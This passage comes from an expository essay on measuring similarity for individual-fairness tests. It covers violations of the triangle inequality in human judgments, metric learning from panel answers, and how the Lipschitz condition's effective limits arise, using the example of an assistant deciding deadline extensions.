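If officials see the days as evenly spaced, B lies halfway between A and C. Suppose they say that A and C each differ more from B than from D. Then the route from A to C through B is longer than the route through D. By segmental additivity, the route through B equals the distance from A to C, so the route through D is shorter than that distance, which violates the triangle inequality. The officials only said which of two differences is larger, so adding a constant to every distance cannot remove the violation.

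Tversky and Gati predicted this kind of failure for separable dimensions, which people can easily attend to one at a time. According to their coincidence hypothesis, two things that differ on both dimensions will seem more different than the two assumptions allow, given how different things seem when they differ on only one. This would be explained if people compare features. The number of extra days requested is exactly the same in A and D, so they share a feature, while A and B match on neither dimension.

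They tested the hypothesis with house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms, each varying on two dimensions. People judged how similar or different the items were, sorted them, drew inferences from one to another and tried to recognize them. The results from all of these tasks supported the hypothesis. The size of the effect depended on how separable the dimensions were, how obvious it was that the items varied on two dimensions, and how easily people could tell apart the values on each dimension.

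Tversky and Gati concluded that the triangle inequality and segmental additivity cannot both hold for separable attributes. Either one could be false, but which one doesn't matter to a tester who uses Euclidean or city-block distance, because those formulas assume both.

Someone who wants to keep the triangle inequality can give up additivity instead. Suppose each gap is replaced by its square root, so that a two-day gap counts as 1.41 and a four-day gap as 2. The distance from A to B is then 2.83 and from A to D only 2, so A is closer to D, as the officials said. Going through D is also no shortcut from A to C, because the distance is 4 either way. In *Similarity, Kernels, and the Triangle Inequality*, Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann (2008) derived a distance without additive segments from Shepard's law, under which similarity falls off exponentially with distance. Their distance also has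 an upper limit, which they consider psychologically appealing. Their derivation is a better defense of giving up additivity than choosing square roots to match the officials' answers, because Shepard's law has independent support.

### From distances to similarities

Most studies ask people how similar things are, not how different, so a test needs a version of the inequality for similarities. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, derived one from Shepard's law, *s* = *e*^(−*d*). They started from the ordinary inequality:

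*d*(*a*, *c*) ≤ *d*(*a*, *b*) + *d*(*b*, *c*)

Putting a minus sign in front of both sides reverses the inequality. Raising *e* to the power of each side then turns the distances into similarities and the sum into a product:

*s*(*a*, *c*) ≥ *s*(*a*, *b*) × *s*(*b*, *c*)

For example, if requests 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.8, and so do requests 2 and 3, then requests 1 and 3 must have a similarity of at least 0.64.

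Adding the two similarities instead of multiplying them would be a mistake. Pothos, Busemeyer and Trueblood (2013), in *A quantum geometric model of similarity*, give the example of distances of 5, 4 and 4, which obey the triangle inequality. Under Shepard's law, the corresponding similarities are 0.007, 0.018 and 0.018. The first is smaller than the sum of the other two, so a tester who required it to be larger would wrongly report a violation.

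The product rule works only if similarity has a true zero and a true maximum. Yearsley and colleagues treat the lowest rating as 0, the highest as 1, and the steps between them as equal. They say they know of no evidence against equal steps, but the position of zero matters too. On a scale from 1 to 9, ratings of 6, 6 and 4 become 0.625, 0.625 and 0.375. The product of the first two is 0.39, so the third is slightly too low to satisfy the rule. But even the least similar requests are all requests for an extension, so the lowest rating might mean a similarity of 0.2. The same ratings then become 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, which satisfy the rule because 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49. This is the problem of the added constant again, because adding a constant to every distance multiplies every similarity by the same fraction.

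The rule also depends on the shape of Shepard's curve. In the Gaussian version, where similarity depends on the square of the distance, the lower limit is weaker. If two of the pairs each have a similarity of 0.8, the remaining pair's similarity only has to be at least 0.41.

### Ratings of forty triplets

Yearsley and colleagues recruited 431 people online and gave each of them one of two lists. One had 19 triplets of countries, such as Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, and the other had 21 triplets of general items, such as a razor, a knife and a fork. People rated all three pairs in every triplet from 1 to 9. The researchers dropped anyone whose ratings hardly varied or fell almost entirely at the two ends of the scale, which left 388 people.

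The researchers decided in advance which pair in each triplet should be the least similar, and tested only that pair's similarity against the product of the other two. Picking whichever pair got the lowest rating would have turned more random errors into apparent violations. They also calculated that a person answering at random would break the rule 25 percent of the time, since that share of the 729 possible combinations of three ratings violates it.

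The share of people who broke the rule was reliably above 25 percent for four of the 19 country triplets and 10 of the 21 general ones. By chance alone, about one triplet in each list should have passed. The table shows the four country triplets that passed, the two highest general triplets, and the lowest triplet in each list. The middle item in each triplet is meant to resemble both of the others.

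| Triplet | People who broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Razor, knife, fork | 59.4% |
| Feather, fur, bear | 54.3% |
| India, Pakistan, Iran | 49.7% |
| Jamaica, Cuba, Russia | 41.4% |
| Mexico, USA, Canada | 39.3% |
| North Korea, China, Japan | 32.5% |
| Australia, UK, Zimbabwe | 7.9% |
| Mule, negotiator, counsellor | 7.6% |

The result for countries is fragile. A rating of 1 for either of the supposedly similar pairs makes that similarity 0, so the product is also 0 and no answer can break the rule. When Yearsley and colleagues left out those ratings, the rate at which random answers would break the rule rose to 33 percent. Fourteen of the 21 general triplets still exceeded that rate, but only three of the 19 country triplets did, which was no longer reliably more than chance.

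The 25 percent benchmark may be too lenient, though Yearsley and colleagues call it conservative. If someone's true similarities lie exactly at the limit, small random errors will push the ratings past it about half the time. Some triplets could well lie at the limit, as requests 1, 2 and 3 do under city-block distance. Only two of the 40 triplets had violation rates above 50 percent, and the triplet of Jamaica, Cuba and Russia was not one of them.

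Yearsley and colleagues chose triplets that seemed likely to violate the triangle inequality, so their figures don't show how often an ordinary triplet would. They describe the result as proof that violations sometimes occur, and accept that the evidence for widespread violations is not strong. They also mention a 2011 study by Voorspoels and colleagues that computed similarities from lists of features instead of asking for ratings, and found violations in at most 0.13 percent of cases.

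### Chains of analogies

People also compare relations. An official might say that a missed bus is to a late form what a flat tire is to a missed meeting. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* looked for cases where likeness between relations fails to carry over. The researchers wrote 12 sets of three word pairs, and one set was nurse and patient, mother and baby, and frog and tadpole. A nurse cares for a patient as a mother cares for a baby, and a baby grows into an adult as a tadpole does, but a nurse is not related to a patient as a frog is to a tadpole.

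Sixty people each rated some of the analogies from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). The two analogies meant to work averaged 5.44 and 5.43, and the one between the two ends of the chain averaged 2.99. The full expected pattern was statistically reliable in 7 of the 12 sets.

The researchers took this as a violation of the triangle inequality, but whether the averages violate it depends on how we turn them into distances. If we subtract each average from 7, the distances are 1.56, 1.57 and 4.01, which clearly violate it. If we subtract from 8 instead, they are 2.56, 2.57 and 5.01, which do not. The product rule also gives mixed results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages are 0.74, 0.74 and 0.33. Under Shepard's law the last figure should be at least 0.55, but under the Gaussian version 0.30 is enough.

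The study also tested two sets of word embeddings, word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014). It represented each relation by subtracting the first word's embedding from the second's, and compared relations by cosine similarity. People find the analogies between the two ends worse than the others, but those analogies did not score reliably lower with either set of embeddings.

The average cosine similarities of 0.74, 0.74 and 0.33 correspond to angles of about 42, 42 and 71 degrees, and three vectors can have those angles between them. The study's conclusion that better embeddings could not overcome the problem is therefore too strong, at least for the averages. A tester who uses embeddings should still try them on a few such chains, because a measure that could show that the ends are unlike may still fail to do so.

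### Replies open to a defender of distance

One reply is that people change which respects they attend to between comparisons. They think about geography when they compare Jamaica with Cuba, and about politics when they compare Cuba with Russia. Suppose an official in the deadline office puts all the weight on illness when comparing requests 1 and 2, and all of it on the applicant's record when comparing requests 2 and 3. Both city-block distances are then 0. But requests 1 and 3 differ in both respects, so their distance is 1 for any two weights that add up to 1. Each comparison uses a proper distance, and the triangle inequality fails only because we have combined distances that use different weights.

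Nosofsky's model of categorization allows such changes in weight, and Krumhansl offered a similar explanation, in which people compare two things only on the dimensions those things share. Yearsley and colleagues object that neither theory predicts which weights or dimensions people will use. Without such predictions, a researcher can choose weights to fit almost any result. They make the same complaint about Tversky's contrast model, which allows violations but does not predict where they will occur.

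Separate evidence indicates that attention does shift. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt found that people judged a target more similar to item A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and yet more similar to C than to A. No fixed set of similarity scores can produce this cycle. Another of their experiments suggested that a dimension's prominence depends on which other objects are shown. The attention reply is therefore more than an after-the-fact explanation, though it still doesn't predict the result for a new triplet. A tester could check it by naming the same respects in every question. If shifting attention caused the violations, they should then mostly disappear.

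Changing the similarity function is a weaker reply. The Gaussian curve seems to suit things that people easily confuse, and people don't confuse Jamaica with Russia. Adopting it here just because the ratings fell below the exponential limit would be fitting the function to the data after the fact. The Gaussian could still be refuted, though, because it also sets a lower limit on similarity.

Pothos and colleagues offer a more unusual alternative, a model that uses the probability rules of quantum mechanics without claiming that the brain depends on quantum physics. In its simplest form, each country is a line through the center of a space, and an arrow represents a person's current thoughts. To compare Russia with Cuba, the model projects the arrow onto the line for Russia, then projects the result onto the line for Cuba. The similarity is the squared length of the final projection. If the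 person's thoughts initially favor none of the countries, similarity is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between the lines.

Suppose the lines for Russia and Jamaica are at right angles, with Cuba halfway between them. If we leave out a factor that is the same for all pairs, the similarity is 1/2 for each neighboring pair and 0 for Russia and Jamaica, which breaks the product rule. These values are also the squares of the cosine similarities we found for requests 1, 2 and 3. Ordinary cosine similarity breaks the rule too, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5 and requests 1 and 3 score 0. But the angles are 45, 45 and 90 degrees, which obey the triangle inequality. So ratings that break the product rule are evidence against combining a distance with Shepard's law, but a model that places cases in a space can still fit them.

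Yearsley and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the quantum model, argue that the model predicts violations without extra assumptions once the countries have been placed in it. But the researchers placed the countries by hand, using the likenesses in Tversky's description. They cannot yet work out the positions from similarity data or decide how many dimensions each country needs. They also chose all 40 triplets to have two similar pairs and one dissimilar pair, and 26 of the triplets did not break the rule reliably more often than random answers would. Until the model can predict which triplets will break the rule, it explains violations only a little better than adjustable attention weights do.

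The attention reply is the most useful one for a fairness test, because a tester can compare every pair of cases in the same respects, with the same weights. An office that does so can reasonably use a distance, even if its officials' unguided impressions of likeness would break the rule.

Any remaining violations may come from only a few cases. *Inducing Metric Violations in Human Similarity Judgements* describes an experiment in which Euclidean distance fitted people's judgments well until a single, carefully constructed item was added. A tester can look for such cases by removing each request in turn and repeating the check. Requests like request 2, which resemble different groups of requests for different reasons, are the most likely to cause violations.

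## Fitting the measure to people's judgments

A tester who compares every pair of cases in the same respects still has to decide how much weight to give each respect. One way is to ask people how alike some of the cases are, then have a program find the weights that best reproduce their answers.

### Whether to copy people's judgments at all

Tversky meant his axioms only to describe how people judge similarity. A fairness test needs a measure that people ought to use, and a measure that perfectly copied the officials' judgments would also copy their mistakes.

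In *Fairness Through Awareness*, the preprint of the 2012 paper that proposed the Lipschitz condition, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) wanted the measure to reflect who is truly alike for the task. Where nobody knows this, they would accept the best approximation society can agree on, provided it was public and open to revision. They expected a regulator to impose the measure or a civil rights organization to propose it, because they did not trust the company making the decisions. They noted that lenders and colleges already use such measures, including credit scores, and argued for making them public.

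Knowing who should approve the measure doesn't tell us how to get its numbers, which Dwork and colleagues considered one of the hardest parts of their proposal. They thought machine learning could partly automate comparisons within a group, but that comparisons between a protected group and everyone else might need human insight.

Those are also the comparisons where prejudice is most likely to matter. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, objects that averaging over a large panel cancels out random errors but not shared ones. Suppose two letters deserve a likeness rating of 8 out of 10, but officials tend to take off 2 points when one of the letters is in broken English. Each official's rating also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 2. The average of 100 officials' ratings will have a random error of only about 0.2, but it will be near 6, and adding more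 officials won't bring it closer to 8. A test based on that average would allow the assistant to treat the two applicants more differently than it should, and so would miss the bias it was meant to find.

Fleisher also raises the emptiness objection, using college admissions as his example. One college might count a black applicant with an SAT score of 1250 as close to a white applicant with 1400, because it thinks the test and unequal access to preparation explain the gap. Another might use race because racism on campus and in the job market makes race a good predictor of success. Each college can define a similarity measure that its own decisions satisfy. He adds that some values have no common scale, so no single distance can represent a comparison that involves them.

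He still thinks testers should consider people's judgments. Ethics has to use judgments about particular cases as evidence, and philosophers check them against principles and revise whichever seems weaker. He recommends using learned measures together with group statistics, such as error rates for each race, which can reveal bias that can't be seen in single pairs.

An office can combine these positions by treating the panel's answers as evidence, publishing the fitted weights, and letting someone with authority remove any weight that nobody would defend in public. If the quality of the applicant's English gets a weight, for example, the office can set it to zero. This is much easier with a short list of named respects than with an embedding.

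### What to ask

A tester can put the question to the panel in several ways.

| Question | Example | What the answer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How alike are requests 1 and 2, from 1 to 9? | A number for the pair, on a scale that people may use differently |
| Triplet | Is request 2 more like request 1 or request 3? | Which of two distances is smaller |
| Better treatment | Should request 2 do at least as well as request 1? | A limit in one direction, with no distance |
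| Unfair decision | The assistant extended request 1 and refused request 3. Is that unfair? | Whether the treatment differed too much |

The last question is the easiest to understand, but it is the hardest to turn into a measure because someone who answers "no" may think that the requests are not alike, or that they are alike but the difference in treatment is acceptable.

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, cite evidence that people find relative judgments easier than absolute ones. But they used absolute ratings because organizations often have records of past ratings and seldom have triplet comparisons.

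Researchers have tried most of these questions. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposed asking a fair-minded "arbiter" and reducing the number of questions by measuring everyone's distance from a few representative people. That method combines triplets with a small number of numerical distances. Gillen and colleagues (2018) needed only a judge who can recognize unfair decisions, and Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) learned from examples such as hand-picked groups of similar people. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, showed each of 43 undergraduates 50 pairs of criminal defendants and asked whether the two defendants in each pair should get equal treatment. Instead of fitting a measure, they used the pairs that a student marked as equal as constraints on a program that predicted reoffending.

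### Learning a distance from triplets

In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) ask the panel only triplet questions, which take the form "Is case *i* more like case *j* or case *k*?" Unlike Ilvento, they allow for wrong answers. They represent each case as a list of numbers, like the two coordinates of our requests.

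People should make more mistakes when the two options are almost equally close. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, expresses this as a probability:

probability of choosing *k* = *e*^(*d*(*i*, *j*)²) / (*e*^(*d*(*i*, *j*)²) + *e*^(*d*(*i*, *k*)²))

The further *j* is from *i*, the more likely people are to choose *k*. Suppose the panel must decide whether request 1 is more like request 2 or request 3. The squared Euclidean distances from request 1 are 1 and 2, so the formula gives a 73 percent chance of choosing request 2. If every distance were twice as long, the squared distances would be 4 and 8, and the chance would rise to 98 percent. The size of the fitted distances therefore reflects how consistently people answer, not how differently an office may treat two applicants, so a tester has to rescale the distances before using them to limit differences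 in treatment.

The distance is a Mahalanobis distance, except that the program learns a matrix *K* to use in place of the inverse covariance matrix. Olson and colleagues assume that only a few combinations of features matter, so two requests that differ only in features with no weight, such as the applicant's name, have a distance of zero.

Such a matrix can be written as *K* = *AA*ᵀ, where *A* has a row for each feature and a column for each combination that matters. The program looks for the *A* that makes the panel's answers most probable, by minimizing the average over all triplets of:

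log(1 + *e*^(−*y*(*d*(*i*, *j*)² − *d*(*i*, *k*)²)))

Here *y* is 1 if the panel chose *k* and −1 if it chose *j*. The program uses gradient descent, changing *A* in small steps, each in the direction that lowers this average fastest. Gradient descent might converge slowly or not at all from a bad starting point, so the program first makes a rough estimate.

1. It takes one case *i* and treats the others as players in a tournament, where the player less like *i* wins each match.
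2. It simulates a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners. The share of time the walk spends at each player gives a score, and the logarithm of the score gives the squared distance from *i*, apart from an unknown constant.
3. It repeats this for every case and subtracts averages to remove the constants.
4. It solves an eigenvector problem, a standard matrix calculation, to find an *A* that roughly reproduces the results.

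Olson and colleagues prove that, after *T* steps of gradient descent with *n* cases, the error in *K* is at most a constant times *e*^(−*T*) + 1/*n*. They assume that the true measure is a Mahalanobis distance, that the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the features meet some statistical conditions.

The guarantee also assumes that the panel answers a fixed share of all possible triplets. One of the experiments had 120 cases and used about half of the 1,685,040 triplets. At ten seconds per answer, a real panel would need more than 2,300 hours to answer that many. Far fewer answers might be enough, since the matrix has few unknowns, but the guarantee doesn't cover that.

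The researchers simulated people's answers in these experiments. For two synthetic data sets and three real ones, about employment, credit card default and diabetes, they drew a "true" matrix at random and generated answers from it. The estimate quickly came close to the true matrix. The researchers then trained a classifier to be fair under the estimated distance and checked it under the true one. Their fairness score compares the classifier's error on a case with its error on a nearby case chosen to be difficult, and should not be much above 1. The scores under the two distances differed by 0.14 to 0.60 percent.

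So the method works when the answers come from the assumed model. The agreement between the fairness scores is weaker evidence, because a classifier that barely reacted to any small change would score close to 1 under both distances. It is not yet known whether real officials answer as the model assumes.

### What the fitted distance hides

A Mahalanobis distance is always symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so the program will return one even if the panel's answers break those rules.

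Suppose most of a panel finds request 1 more like request 2 than request 3, request 2 more like request 3 than request 1, and request 3 more like request 1 than request 2. No symmetric measure fits all three answers, because the distance between 1 and 2 would have to be smaller than the distance between 1 and 3, which would have to be smaller than the distance between 2 and 3, which would have to be smaller than the distance between 1 and 2. If the majorities are the same size, the best fit makes the three distances equal and predicts an even split on every question, so a strong pattern in the answers looks like noise.

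The four requests that differed in days late and extra days wanted cause the same problem, because no choice of *K* can put both A and C closer to D than to B.

A tester can look for such patterns by giving the same triplets to many people and comparing the share who chose each option with the fitted probability. If 80 percent chose an option with a fitted probability of 50 percent, the distance leaves out something that affects people's judgments.

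### When people have judged only some pairs

Even a diligent panel will leave most pairs unjudged. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) collect judgments about which people are equally deserving and store them as links. They then give each person new coordinates that reflect both the links and the rest of the data, so people don't have to specify a distance.

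*FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) goes further and guesses the missing links. Its method is for people or things in a network, such as authors who have written papers together, and alternates between two phases. The first phase trains a model to classify the members of the network, with a penalty for giving linked members different coordinates. In the second, another program predicts which unlinked pairs are also similar and links the most probable pairs. Because that program kept adding links between members who already had some, the researchers made it choose a share of the new links at random.

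On the network of authors, a model without the penalty had an accuracy score of 0.92 out of 1 and a bias of 32,624, where bias is the sum of the differences in treatment between similar members. With the original links alone, accuracy was 0.88 and bias was 8,021. After 15 rounds of expansion, accuracy was 0.78 and bias was 2,780. The method of Lahoti and colleagues reduced bias to 21, but accuracy fell to 0.46. FairExpand ranked first on five of six networks on a score that combined the two measures and gave accuracy more weight.

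The "expert" similarities in these experiments were cosine similarities between the members' features, so a program given those features had a good chance of predicting the similarities. Human judgments of who deserves equal treatment may be harder to extend to new pairs. Random links are also less acceptable in testing than in training, because a tester who used them would report faults in how the assistant treated people whom nobody had judged alike. A tester could still use the predictions to decide which pairs to show the panel next.

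### Whether other options change the answer

Fitted weights are useful only if they hold for new batches of cases. Tversky's question about Austria suggested that they might not, because replacing Poland with Norway moved people's choice from Sweden to Hungary. He found a larger shift with drawn faces. Two groups of 50 people chose which of three faces was most like a neutral one. Both groups saw the same frown and the same smile, but the third face was another smile for one group and another frown for the other. With the extra smile, 44 percent chose the original frown and 42 percent the original smile. With the extra frown, 12 percent chose the original frown and 80 percent the original smile. Across 20 sets of countries, the average shift was 9 percentage points.

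Tversky attributed this to features standing out more when they are useful for sorting, which he called the diagnosticity principle. When two of the faces are smiling, people tend to divide the set into smiling and not smiling, which groups the neutral face with the frowning one.

But the percentages could change without any change in similarity, an effect called substitution. Suppose half of all people think a neutral face is most like a frown, and the other half think it is most like a smile. If the choices are one frown and two smiles, the second half splits between the smiles, so the frown gets 50 percent and each smile gets 25. If the choices are two frowns and one smile, the first half splits instead, and the original frown gets only 25 percent.

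Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated both experiments after registering their plans. People first chose the most similar item and then ranked all three. Splitting cannot affect whether someone ranks the original frown above the original smile, so any change in that ranking would support Tversky's explanation.

| Items | Participants | Shift in rankings toward Tversky's prediction |
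|---|---|---|
| Faces | 254 Dutch students | −2.9 points |
| Faces | 202 American online workers | 17.5 points |
| Countries | 198 Dutch students | −1.2 points |
| Countries | 201 American online workers | 1.2 points |

Choices shifted by an average of 4.75 points, in the direction Tversky found but by much less. The combined effect in the rankings was 0.09 standard deviations (95 percent interval −0.07 to 0.25), so it could easily be zero. Evers and Lakens could not explain why one sample still showed a clear effect. Tversky had reported that rankings confirmed his principle, and Medin and Kroll later found a small effect in rankings of geometric shapes. A small effect therefore remains possible, but the large shifts in the original choices are poor evidence for it.

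Tversky also described an extension effect, in which a wider range of items makes the original ones seem more alike. People rated the similarity of neighboring countries, such as Italy and Switzerland. Average ratings were higher when the list mixed European and American pairs than when all the pairs came from one continent. Being European becomes a noticeable common feature on a mixed list because it no longer applies to every country.

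Substitution cannot affect a triplet question, because there is no third option to draw choices away from a near-duplicate. The extension effect shouldn't change the answers either, at least under the contrast model with additive saliences. Suppose every letter in a batch mentions illness, and the office then adds letters that don't. Illness becomes more salient, but all the original letters share it, so it adds the same amount to both similarities in a triplet of those letters, and the difference between them stays the same.

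Regrouping could still affect a triplet question. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that the distance from *i* to *j* is the same whatever *k* is, but a different *k* may draw attention to different respects. The circular judgments that Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt found suggest that this happens. Letters read earlier in the session could also change which respects seem important. A tester can check for this by including the same few triplets in several otherwise different batches and seeing whether the answers change.

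### How much judges disagree about fairness

Much of the research that collects human judgments for fairness measures uses records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Wang and colleagues asked 20 Americans who had served on juries to rate 200 defendants from these records. Each rater saw a defendant's demographics and criminal history, estimated the risk of a new crime within two years on a five-point scale, and said whether to grant bail.

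On average, the judges granted bail to 43 percent of the defendants they considered likely to reoffend, but the rates for individual judges ranged from 0 to 96 percent. For defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, the range was 0 to 76.5 percent. Judges who gave the same risk rating could therefore reach opposite decisions about bail.

Wang and colleagues fitted Mahalanobis distances on the assumption that defendants with equal or close ratings were alike. The fitted distances were slightly better than Euclidean distance at predicting the ratings of new defendants, and significantly better at predicting which of two defendants had a rating closer to a third's. But these distances measure likeness in perceived risk, so they are open to Fleisher's objection: if the judges overestimate the risk for one race, the fitted distance will reproduce that bias.

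Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, asked 234 participants directly about fairness. The participants saw 14 pairs of Maryland defendants with similar criminal histories. In each pair, a program had labeled one defendant low-risk and the other high-risk. If the measure that selected the pairs is good, people should call the different labels unfair. But 54 percent of the answers in the basic version called them fair, so the measure failed this test more often than it passed. The 54 percent doesn't show how much people disagreed about any one pair, because they may have agreed that the labels were fair for some pairs and unfair for others.

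Other participants also saw the defendants' race, sex or age, and 56, 54 and 58 percent of them, respectively, answered "fair", with no significant differences between versions. In the optional comments, people mostly dismissed race as irrelevant but often used age to justify the different labels, for example because a younger person has more years left to commit crimes. The researchers concluded that a measure should consider age and sex but ignore race. The votes do not support that distinction, and the support for considering age comes from the comments and from legal arguments.

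For text, *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes a program that generates pairs of comments differing in the demographic group they mention. The pairs covered more kinds of change than word swaps do, and annotators considered most of the pairs relevant to whether a toxicity filter treats groups fairly. But the paper advises against using the annotators' labels directly in high-stakes evaluations and warns that people might agree less about other tasks.

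How many judges a tester needs depends on whose views the measure should represent. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) argues that laypeople's judgments matter for policy, and notes that experiments with laypeople typically need hundreds of participants to detect an effect. Wang and colleagues collected thousands of ratings from 20 judges, but those ratings represent only those 20 people's views.

Combining the answers can also hide disagreement. *Elicited Adaptation* (2026) describes a study in which ten annotators judged whether pairs of COMPAS defendants were "similarly situated," 500 pairs for each of two racial groups. The majority vote determined each pair's label, and a tie counted as "not similarly situated." With ten votes on a pair, this rule gives a 6–4 vote the same label as a unanimous one. Counting ties this way also makes "not similarly situated" the more likely label. If each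 annotator is equally likely to say yes or no, a pair is labeled "similarly situated" only 38 percent of the time.

A tester can avoid this by keeping the vote counts. The tester could then limit the main test to pairs that at least eight of ten judges call alike, and report the divided pairs separately. When the assistant treats the two cases in a divided pair differently, many of the judges might have done the same.

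## Turning the measure into a pass-or-fail rule

A measure gives every pair of cases a number, but the tester still has to decide how much the treatment of two cases may differ for a given number. The best-known rule, the Lipschitz condition, uses the distance between the cases as the limit. Unless the distance is a metric, the effective limit for some pairs is stricter than the distance between them, and a system may have to treat two cases identically even though they share nothing.

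### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork and colleagues write their condition as:

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

As before, *M*(*x*) is the system's set of probabilities for case *x*, and *d* is the input measure. *Fairness Through Awareness* discusses two options for the output measure, *D*. One is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability for each outcome. When the only outcomes are an extension and a refusal, this is the difference between the two extension rates. If the assistant grants an extension for request 1 in 70 percent of runs and for request 3 in 50 percent, the distance is 0.2.

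The other measure divides the larger probability of each outcome by the smaller, then takes the logarithm of the largest ratio. Extension rates of 50 and 52 percent are 0.04 apart on this measure, while rates of 1 and 3 percent are 1.1 apart, although the total variation is 0.02 in both cases. Dwork and colleagues thought this measure might be better because it works with input distances of any size, whereas total variation needs input distances that run from about 0 to about 1. But if a tester runs two requests 20 times each and gets no extensions for one and a single extension for the other, the measured ratio is infinite and the pair fails whatever the limit. Total variation is therefore the safer choice for the deadline office, though the proofs that follow work for both measures.

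An assistant that treats everyone identically always passes. Dwork and colleagues dealt with this by choosing, among all the systems that meet the condition, the one with the lowest expected loss. A system that refused everybody would meet the condition but would usually have a high loss. A tester's rule for checking a finished assistant includes no such goal, so the tester has to measure separately whether the answers are any good.

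The condition still holds after later processing. If a clerk acts on the assistant's recommendation alone, the clerk's decisions meet the same limits as the recommendations. If the clerk also reads the letters, the decisions may not meet those limits.

Dwork and colleagues call *d* a metric, but a footnote in their paper sets weaker requirements. The distance can't be negative, must be zero from a case to itself, and must be the same in both directions. Two different cases may be at zero distance, which is useful because two letters that differ only in the applicant's name can then count as fully alike. The distance also need not obey the triangle inequality, which people's judgments of likeness sometimes break. But the rule still imposes that inequality in effect, because the output measure obeys it.

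### How a third case lowers the limit

Dice distance puts requests 1 and 2 at 1/3, requests 2 and 3 at 1/3, and requests 1 and 3, which share no ground, at 1. The stated limit for requests 1 and 3 is therefore 100 percentage points, which is no limit at all. But differences in treatment obey the triangle inequality even when the input distances don't. If *D*(1, 3) is the difference in treatment between requests 1 and 3, then:

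*D*(1, 3) ≤ *D*(1, 2) + *D*(2, 3) ≤ 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3

The first step uses the triangle inequality for *D*, and the second applies the Lipschitz condition to the two close pairs. So the extension rates for requests 1 and 3 may differ by at most 67 points.

The argument works for a chain of any length. For any cases *z*₁ to *zₖ*:

*D*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *z*₁) + *d*(*z*₁, *z*₂) + … + *d*(*zₖ*, *y*)

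The effective limit for two cases, *x* and *y*, is therefore the length of the shortest path between them, where a path's length is the sum of the input distances of its steps. The limit can't be any lower, because a system can meet every stated limit and still treat *x* and *y* that differently. One such system gives every case an extension rate equal to its shortest-path distance from *x*, or 100 percent if that distance is above 1. For our requests, the rates would be 0, 33 and 67 percent.

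One minus cosine has this problem, and it gets worse as letters accumulate. One letter halfway between two embeddings at right angles cuts the effective limit between them from 1 to 0.59. Nine letters spaced evenly between them, 9 degrees apart, cut it to 0.12. A tester with thousands of embedded letters could therefore publish a limit of 100 points for two quite different requests while actually requiring nearly equal treatment.

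The effective limit also depends on which cases the rule covers. Dwork and colleagues apply the condition to real individuals rather than to every description someone could write. Under that approach, an assistant can treat requests 1 and 3 very differently and still pass as long as no one has sent request 2.

### What happens when the distance depends on direction

The footnote does require symmetry, and a tester who ignores this gets an even stricter rule. Total variation is the same in both directions, so a limit on *D*(*x*, *y*) is also a limit on *D*(*y*, *x*). If the two input distances differ, the system has to meet both:

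*D*(*x*, *y*) ≤ the smaller of *d*(*x*, *y*) and *d*(*y*, *x*)

The larger distance has no effect.

Suppose the tester uses one minus containment, which is the share of one request's grounds that the other lacks. Request 2 has every ground in request 1, so the distance from request 1 to request 2 is 0, while the distance from request 2 to request 1 is 1/2. The smaller distance applies, so the assistant must treat the two requests identically. The same is true of requests 3 and 2, so the assistant must also treat requests 1 and 3 identically, though they have no ground in common. In a larger office, if a single letter cited every accepted ground, the assistant would have to treat all letters that cite at least one of those grounds identically.

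A tester might average the two directions first, as with ratings. This gives a milder result, but the average still breaks the triangle inequality. These are the limits for the three requests, in percentage points of extension rate.

| Distance used as the limit | Requests 1 and 2 | Requests 2 and 3 | Requests 1 and 3, stated | Requests 1 and 3, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
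| Dice | 33 | 33 | 100 | 67 |
| One minus cosine | 29 | 29 | 100 | 59 |
| Containment, averaged | 25 | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| Containment, smaller direction | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

### Cutoffs and fixed answers

Instead of graded limits, many testers prefer a cutoff, such as "give the same answer if the distance is at most 0.4." With Dice distance, this rule has the same result as containment. Requests 1 and 2 are 0.33 apart, so they must get the same answer, and so must requests 2 and 3. Requests 1 and 3 must then get the same answer too, even though the distance between them is 1.

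Choosing a proper metric doesn't solve this. Jaccard distance obeys the triangle inequality, but a cutoff of 0.5 still links the three requests. If every close pair must get the same answer, then so must all the cases in a chain of close pairs, and with any cutoff, a long enough chain can link very different cases. A tester can loosen the rule by letting the rates of close pairs differ by, say, five points, which allows requests 1 and 3 to differ by ten.

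The Lipschitz condition becomes a cutoff rule if the assistant always answers the same letter in the same way. Its extension rates are then all 0 or 100 percent, so two cases less than 1 apart must get the same verdict. Under every row of the table, all three requests must therefore get the same verdict. Dwork and colleagues assumed systems that choose partly by chance, which few offices would want for deadlines. An office can avoid the cutoff by testing a score that the assistant produces before the verdict, such as a rating from 0 to 100, though applicants will care more about the verdict.

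### Publishing the effective limits or repairing the measure

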